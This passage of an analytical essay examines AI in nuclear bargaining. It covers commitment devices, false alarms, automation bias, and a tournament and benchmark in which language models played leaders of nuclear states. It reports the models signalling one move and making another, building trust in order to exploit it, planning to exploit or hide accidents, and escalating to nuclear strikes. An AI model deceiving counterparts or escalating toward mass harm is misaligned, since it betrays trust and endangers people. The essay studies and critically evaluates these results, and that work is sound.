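Tennenholtz made several other assumptions that fit a nuclear crisis badly. The programs run on a shared computer in an agreed language. A player who submits a faulty program gets a very bad payoff, while the others get very good ones, but a fault in a launch system could ruin everyone. Tennenholtz also noted that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to carry out their choices, so a hidden override could intervene between a program's choice and the missiles.

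### Sharing secrets only with a trustworthy program

In Tennenholtz's games, players can read each other's programs and have no private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton extended the idea to players who do have private information. In their games, each player submits a device that selects an action and either reveals or withholds the player's private information, depending on the devices the other players submit.

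In the example of the two countries, Country 2's device would reveal the strength of its army and its weak point only to a device committed to offering a fair split and leaving the weak point alone. If Country 1 submitted any other device, it would learn nothing and be punished, possibly by war. With the figures above, a fair split might be 70 for Country 2 and 30 for Country 1, compared with 60 and 0 if they fought.

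DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such devices can support any achievable outcome in which each player, given its private information, expects at least as much as it could expect if the others punished it. This includes every efficient outcome, one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. So hidden strength need not lead to war. But, as in Tennenholtz's result, many outcomes qualify, and the players still have to agree on one.

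They also designed a program that does this by simulation. Like Oesterheld's, it sometimes cooperates unconditionally, so an opponent can exploit it slightly. If the chance of unconditional cooperation at each step is ε and the largest payoff in the game is *u*, switching to another program can gain a player at most

*u* × [1/(1 − ε)² − 1].

With ε at 1 percent and *u* at 100, the most a player could gain is about 2.

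The proofs assume that players can stay silent but can't make false disclosures, that they start with the same beliefs about the odds of each possible secret, and that they share a trustworthy random signal. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no present-day human institution or AI system has the transparency and commitment ability their framework needs. They discuss several practical obstacles, all of which would be worse between rival militaries:

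- Each side has to show that the code it shared is the code that governs its behaviour. A military could share one program and connect its missiles to another.
- Anyone who reads the code may also read the secrets in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping secrets in a separate module, or putting copies of both programs in a secure box that reports only what the programs have agreed to disclose and deletes everything if a copy tries to send more. A military would have to trust this box with its launch software, and its rival would have to trust the same box.
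- A program that knows it is in a simulation can cooperate there and defect in reality. DiGiovanni and Clifton's design hides from each program how deep in the chain of simulations it is. A launch system might still notice that its radar data was artificial.
- A neural network's commitments may be buried in a huge set of numbers. Independently trained systems may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

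The last obstacle is that the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same information, even if both are completely honest. Fearon's strictly rational states would reach the same conclusions, but he accepted that real analysts may disagree about something complicated. Two teams could study the same network for months and still disagree about whether it would fire.

The coordination would also have to happen before the crisis, between states that expected to threaten each other. Two states that wanted to avoid war might make the effort, but a state that hoped to win concessions with a hidden override would not want the technology to work.

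### The same behaviour under different ideas of deterrence

A target with good information about a machine still has to interpret what the machine does, and governments don't all mean the same thing by deterrence. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) compared Western ideas of deterrence with the Russian concept of *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, which is closer in meaning to "strategic restraining" or "holding back" than to "deterrence".

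Western deterrence relies mainly on the threat of responding to an attack. The Russian concept of deterrence also includes acting early to limit what an opponent can do. It combines nuclear weapons with conventional forces and information operations, in peacetime as well as war. Russia's 2024 policy document on nuclear deterrence calls for keeping an adversary uncertain about "the scale, time and place of retaliatory action". Russian military thinkers also write about reflexive control, which means shaping what an opponent perceives so that it reasons its way to the decision Russia wants.

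Suppose a Russian machine disperses mobile missiles early in a crisis. An American warning system assumes that Russia would do this in 80 percent of crises in which it planned an attack and in 10 percent of other crises. If the system initially put the chance of a planned attack at 5 percent, it would raise that to about 30 percent. But if Russia's preference for early action led it to disperse missiles in 60 percent of the crises in which it planned no attack, the correct estimate would be only about 7 percent.

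A Russian system whose designers expected manipulation could make the opposite mistake and treat an honest American statement about what would trigger a launch as a trick.

Zatsepina argues that AI could amplify such errors, because decisions would come faster and officials might regard the machine's output as more objective than human judgement. The available training data is also incomplete, because governments keep many nuclear close calls secret. But her argument is conceptual. She makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in its nuclear decisions, and her case study covers only one country.

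The contrast between Russian and Western thinking can also be exaggerated, since Schelling, who wanted threats to leave something to chance, was American. The wording in the Russian document makes it clear that Russia would retaliate and leaves only the form of retaliation uncertain.

### Strategy or malfunction

Zatsepina distinguishes three kinds of escalation. In deliberate escalation, a state means to cross a line. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on purpose but doesn't expect the other side to see the action as escalatory. Accidental escalation comes from unplanned events such as a technical failure. All three can look alike from outside. If a machine sends bombers towards a border, recalls them and triples its demand within an hour, it may be following a policy of acting partly at random, it may have misread the target's movements, or it may be malfunctioning.

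Before deciding whether to concede, the target needs to know whether the machine's behaviour is deliberate or a malfunction. In the chicken example, suppose refusing carries a 3 percent risk of disaster. Conceding ends that risk if the behaviour is deliberate, but leaves it at 3 percent if the machine is malfunctioning. The target should concede only if it thinks the chance of a malfunction is below about 35 percent. If the risk of disaster is 6 percent, that limit rises to about 68 percent. Above the limit, the target would do better to refuse and prepare for a launch.

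An owner who wants to benefit from a machine's erratic behaviour has to persuade the target that the machine is working properly. This gets harder the more random the machine looks. The owner's word is weak evidence, because he might call a fault deliberate to win a concession or hide a weakness in his arsenal. He might also blame a fault for something he ordered, to escape condemnation.

The target's general view of the technology will affect its guess. Horowitz describes a life cycle in which people first overestimate a technology and later may trust it too little. He is writing mainly about the militaries that use AI, but an opponent could make the same mistakes. A target that overrates the machine may mistake a fault for a strategy, and one that underrates it may do the opposite.

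Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War's Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which states would share information about how they deploy military systems that use machine learning. Such an agreement could stop an accident from escalating when neither side is making demands. During a dispute, the target of a threat would still have to decide how much to believe of what the system's owner reports.

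## How language models bargain in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can put language models in charge of invented states and record their announcements, actions and explanations. Two 2024 studies started this line of work. Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in war games between invented nations, in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a US–China game without nuclear options.

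In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) summarised a tournament that bears more directly on unpredictability, because its players could announce one move and make another. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. The games ran to 329 turns and produced about 780,000 words of written reasoning, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*.

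### How a turn works

The two states, Alpha and Beta, loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has more nuclear weapons and Beta has the larger army. Each model gets a profile of its own leader, an intelligence report on the other side and a description of the crisis. Every turn it picks one of 30 options, which run from complete surrender through sanctions and ground attacks to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The program gives each option a score that the models can't see, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. A nuclear strike on a single military target scores 450.

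A turn goes like this:

1. **Reflection.** Each model assesses the situation, its own judgement and its opponent's honesty. It can see what the opponent announced and did over the last five turns, and a reminder of any dramatic deception stays in view for longer.
2. **Forecast.** It predicts the opponent's next action and rates the risk of a miscalculation.
3. **Signal.** It announces what it intends to do, and it can add a conditional threat.
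4. **Action.** It chooses what it will really do and explains the choice privately.
5. **Result.** The program reveals both actions. The side with the higher score gains territory in proportion to the gap, and both sides lose some of their forces.
6. **Accidents.** Any action at the nuclear level, which starts with announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, has a 5 to 15 percent chance of moving one to three steps up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident knows it was one.
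7. **Victory check.** A side that is ahead by 5 points of territory wins. Otherwise the next turn begins, and both models can now see what the other announced.

In turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was ahead by 3.98 points. It noted that GPT-5.2 had not carried out a recent nuclear threat and forecast that GPT-5.2 would stage a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy major cities, an option that scores 850, and won by knockout.

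Territory changed hands in that game because of the scoring formula, not because Claude conceded anything. Until one side has used a nuclear weapon, the program scores a threat against cities at only 350. After that, it scores the threat higher than an actual strike on a military target. A player can therefore win without gaining a concession, so the win rates are weak evidence of whether threats frighten anyone.

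Each model receives the other's signal only after both have acted, so a signal can't make the opponent back down in the same turn. It can only affect later turns, by building the sender's reputation.

### Three ways of using signals

The table gives the results that bear on unpredictability. A signal counts as matched if the action was within 50 points of it.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
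|---|---|---|---|
| Turns in which it treated unpredictability as a strategy | 14% | 0% | 29% |
| Signals matched | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| How often opponents rated its signals highly credible | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| All wins against other models | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

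Gemini came closest to real unpredictability. It did more than it had announced on 24 percent of turns and less on 26 percent, so its opponents couldn't correct for a consistent bias. Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait", and Payne compared its approach to Nixon's madman theory.

Claude's deceptions were more selective. Its actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time when they scored below 200. Actions scoring between 200 and 500 exceeded its signals 70 percent of the time, and those above 500 did so 60 percent of the time. Payne sees this as a plan to build trust when little was at stake and exploit it later, and some of Claude's private reasoning supports this interpretation. In one game, it wrote that its opponent probably expected restraint and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation".

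But the way the study measures deception exaggerates the pattern. Conventional options are close together on the scale, so a player that announces comprehensive sanctions (30) and then sends in ground troops (70) still counts as matching its signal. Most nuclear options are 75 to 150 points apart, so going one step beyond the signal usually counts as deception. The figures also group turns by Claude's action rather than its signal, and even a player whose actions strayed from its signals at random would tend to exceed them on the turns when it acted most forcefully.

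GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between games. Without a deadline, it mostly announced restraint and practised it, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight and used nuclear weapons in every one. But the scenarios with deadlines were also more alarming in other ways. In one, the side that struck first would probably survive and the other faced annihilation. In another, defeat would destroy the regime and "all options must be considered". The study acknowledges that it can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. However, GPT-5.2 had held back in the first-strike scenario in earlier rounds in which nobody enforced the deadline, which hints that the deadline itself mattered.

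A player with a reputation for restraint can win a war by surprise attack but can't gain concessions that way, because the opponent isn't afraid until it is too late to give in. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of unfulfilled threats shortly before GPT-5.2 annihilated it.

The study cites one of those two games as an example of GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat but made only a conventional attack. On turn 19, it announced a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes and chose exactly that, but an accident turned the campaign into strategic nuclear war, which the record shows as a full strategic attack.

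### Whether unpredictability paid

Three models are too few to show a relationship between mentioning unpredictability and winning, so Gemini's poor record is only weak evidence against the madman strategy. Gemini mentioned unpredictability most often and won the fewest games, losing five of its six against Claude. But it split its games with GPT-5.2 3–3, even though GPT-5.2 almost never mentioned unpredictability. Claude, the most successful model, mentioned it on one turn in seven.

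The models also played few games. If every game had been a coin toss, Gemini would have had about a 19 percent chance of winning four or fewer of its twelve, and an 11 percent chance of winning at most one of its six against Claude. The ranking also depends partly on the mix of games. Gemini and GPT-5.2 each played eight games with a deadline and four without, and GPT-5.2 did far better with a deadline. If the two kinds of game had counted equally, GPT-5.2 would have won 38 percent and Gemini 31 percent.

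Gemini may also have lost for reasons unrelated to unpredictability. Its predictions of the opponent's next action were the least accurate of the three models, off by 149 points on average, compared with 85 for Claude and 97 for GPT-5.2. A player that misreads its opponent this badly would probably do poorly with any strategy.

Gemini also seems to have made few clear demands. Of the 285 threats the study identified of the form "if you do this, I will do that", GPT-5.2 made 241 and Claude 34, which leaves about ten for Gemini. The method may have missed threats that Gemini phrased differently, but if the count is roughly right, Gemini had the same problem as Nixon in 1969. Its opponents could see that it was behaving strangely but not what would make it stop.

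Clear threats didn't work well either. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of conditional threats. The rate was almost the same for Claude (29 percent) and GPT-5.2 (27 percent), although Claude was much more likely to escalate after giving a warning.

Payne writes that when a model used tactical nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time, and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) gives the same figure for nuclear use. In the study's full results, however, the 25 percent covers 268 nuclear-level actions, some of which were only announcements. The results list the rate for nuclear use and higher rungs of the escalation ladder as 18 percent in one place and 14 percent (4 out of 28) in another. Without a figure for how often opponents de-escalated after conventional moves, it is hard to say whether nuclear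 threats made them more cautious, less cautious or neither.

Games in which a model played itself suggest that credibility doesn't always prevent escalation. When Claude played Claude, each side rated the other as highly credible, yet they crossed the nuclear threshold on turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also trusted each other's signals, but their game lasted the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear announcements. Each pairing played only once, but the difference makes sense, because a player who expects a credible opponent to attack may attack first.

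### Accidents and the brink

The accidents make the tournament a partial test of brinkmanship. They happened in 18 of the 21 games and affected 46 actions. This is roughly what one would expect, since at a 10 percent risk per action, two sides that spend five turns at the nuclear level have about a 65 percent chance of at least one accident.

All three models considered how to exploit their own accidents. After one, GPT-5.2 wrote that it now had a "'madman' window", because Beta might believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably. Claude thought that an accident might give it cover for a deliberate nuclear move. Gemini planned to use the impression that it was more willing to take risks than it really was. (The study places this last remark on turn 16 of a scenario limited to 15 turns, in a self-play game that it elsewhere says lasted nine, so at least one of these details is wrong.)

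No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although they were prompted to consider doing so. Opponents treated these accidental escalations as deliberate. For example, GPT-5.2 took one of Claude's accidents as evidence that Claude had a consistent tendency to escalate.

The study doesn't measure whether opponents conceded more after an accident, so the models' plans show only that the models can describe the idea. Hiding an accident also weakens a state's bargaining position, because the state then seems to have escalated on purpose and might do so again even after a concession. Admitting the accident tells the other side that the danger comes from the crisis and will pass if the crisis ends.

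*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, criticises the accident rule because it can only make actions more aggressive. Three games reached strategic nuclear war. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and a campaign of tactical strikes respectively, and the accident rule escalated those choices. In the third, a game about fear of a first strike, Gemini chose strategic war deliberately on turn 4. The post also objects that the study counts accidents in each model's action totals, which makes the models look more aggressive than their choices were.

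The post suggests that Claude avoided strategic war partly by luck. Claude never chose strategic war, but it reached the point of threatening cities ten times, and from there an accidental escalation of two or three steps would have started one. If each threat carried a 10 percent chance of an accident, and accidents of one, two and three steps were equally likely, the chance of making ten such threats without a strategic war would be only about 50 percent. A human leader who copied Claude's strategy would be taking that risk with real cities.

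### How much of the madman was in the script

Unpredictability was written into the role of Beta's leader before any model played it. His profile describes him as "unpredictable, cunning, dramatic", with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado" and behaviour that keeps adversaries guessing. Alpha's leader is cautious, intellectual and concerned about his image.

Gemini's remarks follow its briefing closely. On the first turn of a game against Claude, it wrote that its "intuitive with bravado" style and unpredictable behaviour were tools it used intentionally. It had not yet done anything in the game, so its reputation for unpredictability could only have come from the briefing. Claude did the same when it played that role. Among its examples of Gemini's thinking, the study includes a remark about an unpredictable reputation keeping the other side guessing, but Claude wrote that remark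 on the first turn of its game against itself.

The script also gave Alpha an intelligence report that describes Beta's leader as erratic and prone to dramatic gestures, and rates his tolerance for risk as "dangerously high". When GPT-5.2 played against Gemini, it wrote that the other leader's profile suggested erratic, dramatic gestures and a dangerously high risk tolerance. GPT-5.2 was largely repeating its briefing, but the study treats this as a perceptive judgement that emerged from play.

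The script does not fully explain the models' behaviour. Every model played both roles and reportedly kept the same general style in each. GPT-5.2 played Beta without adopting unpredictability as a strategy, and both Gemini and GPT-5.2 made their remarks about exploiting an accident while playing the cautious Alpha.

Still, the study doesn't report how often each model invoked unpredictability in each role. If Gemini played both roles for the same number of turns, its overall rate of 29 percent could mean that it invoked unpredictability on 58 percent of its turns as Beta and never as Alpha, or on 29 percent of its turns as each. Only the second pattern would be evidence of a preference for unpredictability that Gemini might bring to a real command. Giving both leaders the same neutral profile would be a simple way to test which pattern is closer to the truth.

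### Why no model conceded

No model in the tournament ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. This is the most quoted result apart from the nuclear strikes, and Payne called it perhaps the most alarming finding. He suggests that training may have made surrender hard for the models to learn, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

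A simpler explanation is that the tournament's rules count losing territory and having one's cities destroyed as the same loss, whereas in the chicken example a nuclear disaster is a hundred times worse than losing a standoff. If winning is worth +1 and either kind of loss is worth −1, conceding gives −1 for certain, while refusing gives 1 − 2*r* on average, where *r* is the risk of disaster. Refusing is therefore better at any risk below 100 percent.

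A side that launches a strategic nuclear attack can still win, because the program treats the war as mutual destruction only if both sides launch one on the same turn. The prompts described nuclear war as devastating, but the models also had information about how the winner would be decided. In one of its final turns against Gemini, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was losing on "the only victory metric (territory)".

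The scenarios also discouraged concessions. All seven included a warning to at least one side that backing down, losing or failing to act would have terrible consequences, such as the defection of allies or the end of the regime. A model that conceded had no way to make its opponent stop, and the opponent could take more territory on the next turn.

In one game, set in the scenario about fear of a first strike, Claude opened by keeping its forces at their starting positions, and Gemini responded by de-escalating. Claude then gradually built up its position and won. GPT-5.2 fared similarly to Gemini when it showed restraint in games without deadlines. Models that were threatened in this tournament therefore had good reason to expect that giving way would make things worse.

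Some of the models' choices also come closer to a concession than the headline suggests. The models chose 45 times to "return to start line", which sends all forces back to their pre-crisis positions. The study classes this as the status quo, but Alpha was the aggressor in every game, so for Alpha it could mean abandoning an attack.

Others have made parts of this argument. The blog post *Trigger-Happy AI?* attributes the results to the rules of a zero-sum game and notes that Claude Sonnet 4 was out of date when the study used it. The news report *AI goes nuclear* (2026) says a senior researcher at the RAND Corporation questioned whether the study's design encouraged escalation.

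In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (2026), Panda, who studies nuclear escalation, and Reddie, a wargaming expert, instead attribute the models' behavior to their training data, though they acknowledge that this is only a plausible guess. The models learn from public texts, and the classics of nuclear strategy focus mostly on threats and resolve, with much less on how to end a war or live with defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while officials' private doubts probably never reach the training data.

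Their main objection is that games between language models show how language models behave, not how people do. This is a good reason not to use the tournament to predict what a president would do. It matters less for judging an AI commander, which might well be built from a language model. The tournament's relevance to such a system would depend on whether the system behaves the same way in a real war, which we can't learn from the tournament.

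The study suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people rate highly, and that a deadline can overcome this restraint without removing it completely. This is speculation, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI trained the model. Panda and Reddie mistakenly say the study attributes escalation to this training.

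### Asking the same question many times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tests models without a game to win. It has 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country making the decision and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models from American and Chinese developers, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than those in the tournament, answered each prompt five times.

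In the escalation scenarios, each model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. Gemini recommended using nuclear force more often than any other model, but in only 1.9 percent of its answers. It was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58 percent.

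Models in the tournament seem far more aggressive. The study counted a nuclear strike in 20 of the 21 games, but this makes nuclear use sound more routine than it was, because a single strike in a long game is enough for that game to count. According to the LessWrong post, no model used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in more than about 11 percent of its actions. Nuclear-level actions of any kind, including announcements, made up at least 40 percent of the choices.

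The two studies gave the models different options, and a model advising on a single question faces no pressure from an opponent, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. But the models presumably learned from much the same strategic literature. If that literature were the main cause of the escalation in the tournament, the benchmark would probably show more escalation than it did. The difference suggests that the tournament's rules and scenarios had a large effect.

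Jensen and colleagues also tested alarming language directly, by adding a statement that the state's survival was at stake and another that mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. The additions made nuclear answers more common for three of the eight models. Wording like that in the tournament's scenarios can therefore push some models towards nuclear options.

Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Only the country's name changed between scenarios, so the difference came from the name and whatever the models associated with it. Something similar may have happened with Beta's leader. A commercial language model might give more reckless advice to a state with a reputation for recklessness, without being instructed to, and an opponent could discover this by running the same test. Jensen and colleagues note that treating countries differently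 may sometimes be sensible, but their design can't show when it is.

The models were also unpredictable in a more basic way, because they often answered the same prompt differently. All five answers matched on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Even a model that gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time would give the same answer all five times on only about 44 percent of prompts. But it would give the same answer at least four times on about 84 percent of prompts, while the real models did so on 67 percent. The models seem to have answered some prompts consistently and varied a good deal on others.

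Some of this variation comes from a setting that makes the model choose its words partly at random, and some may come from the order of the options, which changed on every run. If the model chose a nuclear option 20 percent of the time, a rival that had a copy of it and could guess the prompt could estimate that rate to within about 4 percentage points with only 400 runs. But a benchmark of single decisions can't show whether the rate would fall after a concession.

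Jensen and colleagues review other research suggesting that the variation can come from details no strategist would choose to base a decision on. Shrivastava and colleagues found that models changed their decisions in a crisis simulation when the researchers reworded the prompt. Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. An AI commander this sensitive to wording or language would be unpredictable to its owner as well as its opponent, and the owner couldn't safely promise that a concession would end the danger.

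### Simulations closer to real wars

Leo Keay's RUSI article *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that abstract games like the King's College tournament offer limited insight into real escalation. Keay instead simulates specific wars, including one between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. He gives the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, requires it to weigh escalation against restraint, and repeats the process hundreds of times.

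In Keay's simulations, states tend to use nuclear weapons when they are about to lose a conventional campaign, before their survival is at risk. The strikes are usually limited and rarely produce a decisive victory. The most common results are stalemates, pauses or bargaining after severe damage. Keay says exercises with human players pointed to the same threshold for nuclear use.

These results are quite different from those of a tournament in which nearly every game ended in a knockout. But Keay doesn't name the model or give any figures, so it is hard to judge how reliable the patterns are. The material he supplied may also have shaped the results. A model given material about limited nuclear war and required to consider restraint is likely to produce more limited wars, just as a model told to play an unpredictable leader is likely to talk about unpredictability.

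Simulations with people would be more informative about bargaining. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes open-ended war games in which people play alongside or against characters run by language models. The project was about teamwork between people and AI, but a similar game could test whether people give in to an erratic machine, and whether they still give in after it makes a second demand.

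## What can go wrong when control is delegated

The accidents in the King's College tournament came from a rule in the program. A state that gave a real machine control of nuclear weapons would face false alarms, hacking and software that pursued the wrong goal. It could also face disaster without any malfunction if its opponent had built a similar machine.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that automation, if used properly, could make nuclear forces safer by making operations more reliable, preventing accidents and giving leaders more time to decide. But they thought machine learning was too immature to run nuclear operations without human control. They expected benefits mostly in warning and communications, which would reduce some of the dangers of delegating the launch decision much more than others.

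### When both sides commit

Suppose each of two states can switch on a machine that will launch unless the other gives way. If only one does, it gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If both do, neither can back down and each loses 1,000.

| | B commits | B doesn't commit |
|---|---|---|
| **A commits** | −1,000, −1,000 | +10, −10 |
| **A doesn't commit** | −10, +10 | 0, 0 |

If A thinks B will commit with probability *p*, committing gives A an average of 10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, and holding back gives −10*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 1 percent. If neither state can see what the other has done, the only equilibrium in which both behave the same way is for each to commit 1 percent of the time. Each then loses 0.1 on average, so both do worse than if neither could build such a machine. The average wins and losses from one-sided commitments cancel out, so the whole loss comes from the 1 in 10,000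 chance that both commit.

The average loss of 0.1 depends on each side correctly guessing that the other has a 1 percent chance of committing. If each leader thinks the chance is only half a percent, both will commit and disaster is certain. Threatening something less terrible increases the average loss. If each side loses 100 instead of 1,000 when both commit, each commits 10 percent of the time and the average loss rises to 1.

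If B can see that A has already committed, B will hold back and lose 10, so each side wants to commit first. Suppose that in a crisis lasting 100 hours, each side picks a random moment to commit and does so unless it has already seen the other commit. If it takes an hour to detect a commitment, there is about a 2 percent chance that both commit, and each side loses about 20 on average. If it takes ten hours, the chance is 19 percent. Each side could also do better by moving a little earlier than its rival, which pushes both towards committing in the first hour, before either can detect the other's commitment.

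Other states could well be slow to detect that a state has given up control, because it may have no way to show them. Horowitz and colleagues compare this to a driver in the game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window, so the other driver doesn't know that he can no longer swerve.

A designer could program the machine to stand down if the rival had committed first. But then the rival would gain by falsely claiming to have committed first, so the machine would need a reliable way to check the claim.

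Better engineering wouldn't solve this problem, since two machines that always work as designed are more likely to destroy both sides than two that sometimes fail. The optimists' best answer is that most leaders won't build these machines because, as Horowitz notes, they want to keep control over escalation. But a leader who is sure his rival would never build one has the most to gain from building one himself.

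### False alarms

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet nuclear attack with 99.9 percent certainty, as Wright (2015) recounts in *The Moon and Nuclear War*. The radar had picked up echoes from the moon, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, which made an attack very unlikely.

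In 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer responsible for alerting the leadership, put the odds of a real attack at 50–50. He described "a funny feeling in my gut" and couldn't see why the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He reported a malfunction, and the warning turned out to be false.

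A sensor can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it reports an attack, because attacks are rare. Suppose a system detects 99.9 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, a machine that launched at every alarm would be wrong about 99 times out of 100.

These two cases don't show that people are good at judging warnings in general. Both alarms were false, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without thinking would also have been right both times. And if Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide what to do.

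Neither alarm would have triggered the Soviet Perimeter system, because it required signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. A system that launched on warning, as Lowther and McGiffin proposed for the United States, would have lacked that protection. William Odom of the White House national security staff raised a similar concern in 1979, soon after the US war plan gained an option to launch missiles while under attack. In a memo published by the National Security Archive (2019), he wrote that warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack. He added that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos.

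False alarms also weaken the assurance a state making demands can give that the target will be safe if it concedes. Suppose a machine monitors for a forbidden troop movement and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of wrongly detecting one and launching. If it stays on for a year after the target concedes, the risk of disaster is about 3.6 percent. In the chicken example from the start, the target would then concede only if refusing carried a risk of at least about 5.5 percent, instead of 2.

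#### Could AI make warnings more reliable?

Schwartz and Horowitz's preprint, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), cites Cox and Williams (2021), among others, for the claim that AI could make nuclear early warning more accurate. This might reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Horowitz and colleagues also suggest the simpler improvement of displaying what the sensor measured. Petrov's screen showed "launch" when the satellite had only measured a flash, and showing "flash" would have left the interpretation to him.

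But reducing false alarms usually means missing more real attacks, and vice versa. Suppose each of two independent sensors gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and misses 5 percent of real attacks. If the machine acts only when both report an attack, the chance of a false alarm on any day falls to one in a million, but the machine misses nearly 10 percent of real attacks. A state that fears a disarming strike might not accept that miss rate. Chinese officials, for example, reportedly worry more about missing an attack than about a false alarm, so China might use better technology mainly to miss fewer attacks.

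Horowitz and colleagues also doubt that software can estimate the chance of an imminent first strike, since there is no real data on the lead-up to one. A state preparing to strike first may look much like one preparing to launch as soon as it comes under attack. Software can also fail in conditions its designers forgot to consider. In 2007 a fault disabled navigation, fuel systems and some communications on eight American F-22 fighters when they crossed the international date line.

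The argument that only people understand the wider context is weaker than it was in 2019. A current language model could take into account that Khrushchev was in New York during the 1960 false alarm, and might well treat the small number of missiles reported in 1983, only five, as a reason for doubt. But the models in the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark often answered the same question differently on different runs, so an AI that once judged an alarm to be false, as Petrov did in 1983, might not do so again.

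The optimists make a good case for AI that helps people judge warnings. Better warning would also make a delegated system safer, but perhaps not by enough to make up for losing the officer who might catch its mistakes.

### Speed and automation bias

Keeping an officer in place helps only if he is willing to doubt the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

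During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say over firing, but they believed incorrect signals from their automated radar. Horowitz and colleagues report that Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". The psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in flight simulations that people with a very good but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed problems the aid didn't flag, and they followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

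A more accurate machine can make the whole system less safe if people check it less carefully. Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm in 1 percent of crises and an alert officer catches 90 percent of these errors. A false alarm then gets past him in 1 crisis in 1,000. If a new system gives a false alarm in only 0.2 percent of crises, but the officer trusts it so much that he catches only 10 percent of its errors, the rate rises to 1.8 in 1,000.

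Bias can also affect the information that people feed into a machine. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence agency, developed a computer program called VRYAN during the Cold War to compare the two superpowers' strength. The program was supposed to warn Soviet leaders when they would have to strike first to prevent the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched what the leaders already feared, so the results seemed to confirm those fears. In 1983 Moscow reportedly put some forces on higher alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise. It is hard to know how much VRYAN contributed, because the leaders were already afraid.

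Time pressure makes it harder to question a machine, and people in a hurry rely more on intuitive judgements. Horowitz writes that states afraid of losing a fast conventional war might adopt riskier policies, such as launching on warning or delegating launch authority in advance.

Johnson's *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022) illustrates the danger with a fictional war over Taiwan. At 6:30 in the morning, a Taiwanese patrol boat sinks a Chinese drone vessel. AI advisory systems in Washington and Beijing classify each side's precautions as preparations for an attack, and at 7:55 the American system recommends a limited nuclear strike. Human leaders authorise the attacks, and afterwards the designers can't explain the systems' advice. The story shows how leaders could have the final say and still have almost no time to question the advice, though it isn't evidence that such a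 war is likely.

Faster machines could also give leaders more time. If a missile takes 15 minutes to arrive and people need eight minutes to confirm the attack, the leader has seven minutes to decide. Software that confirmed it in three minutes would leave 12. But a state that had delegated the decision to launch would benefit from the extra time only if it programmed the machine to wait.

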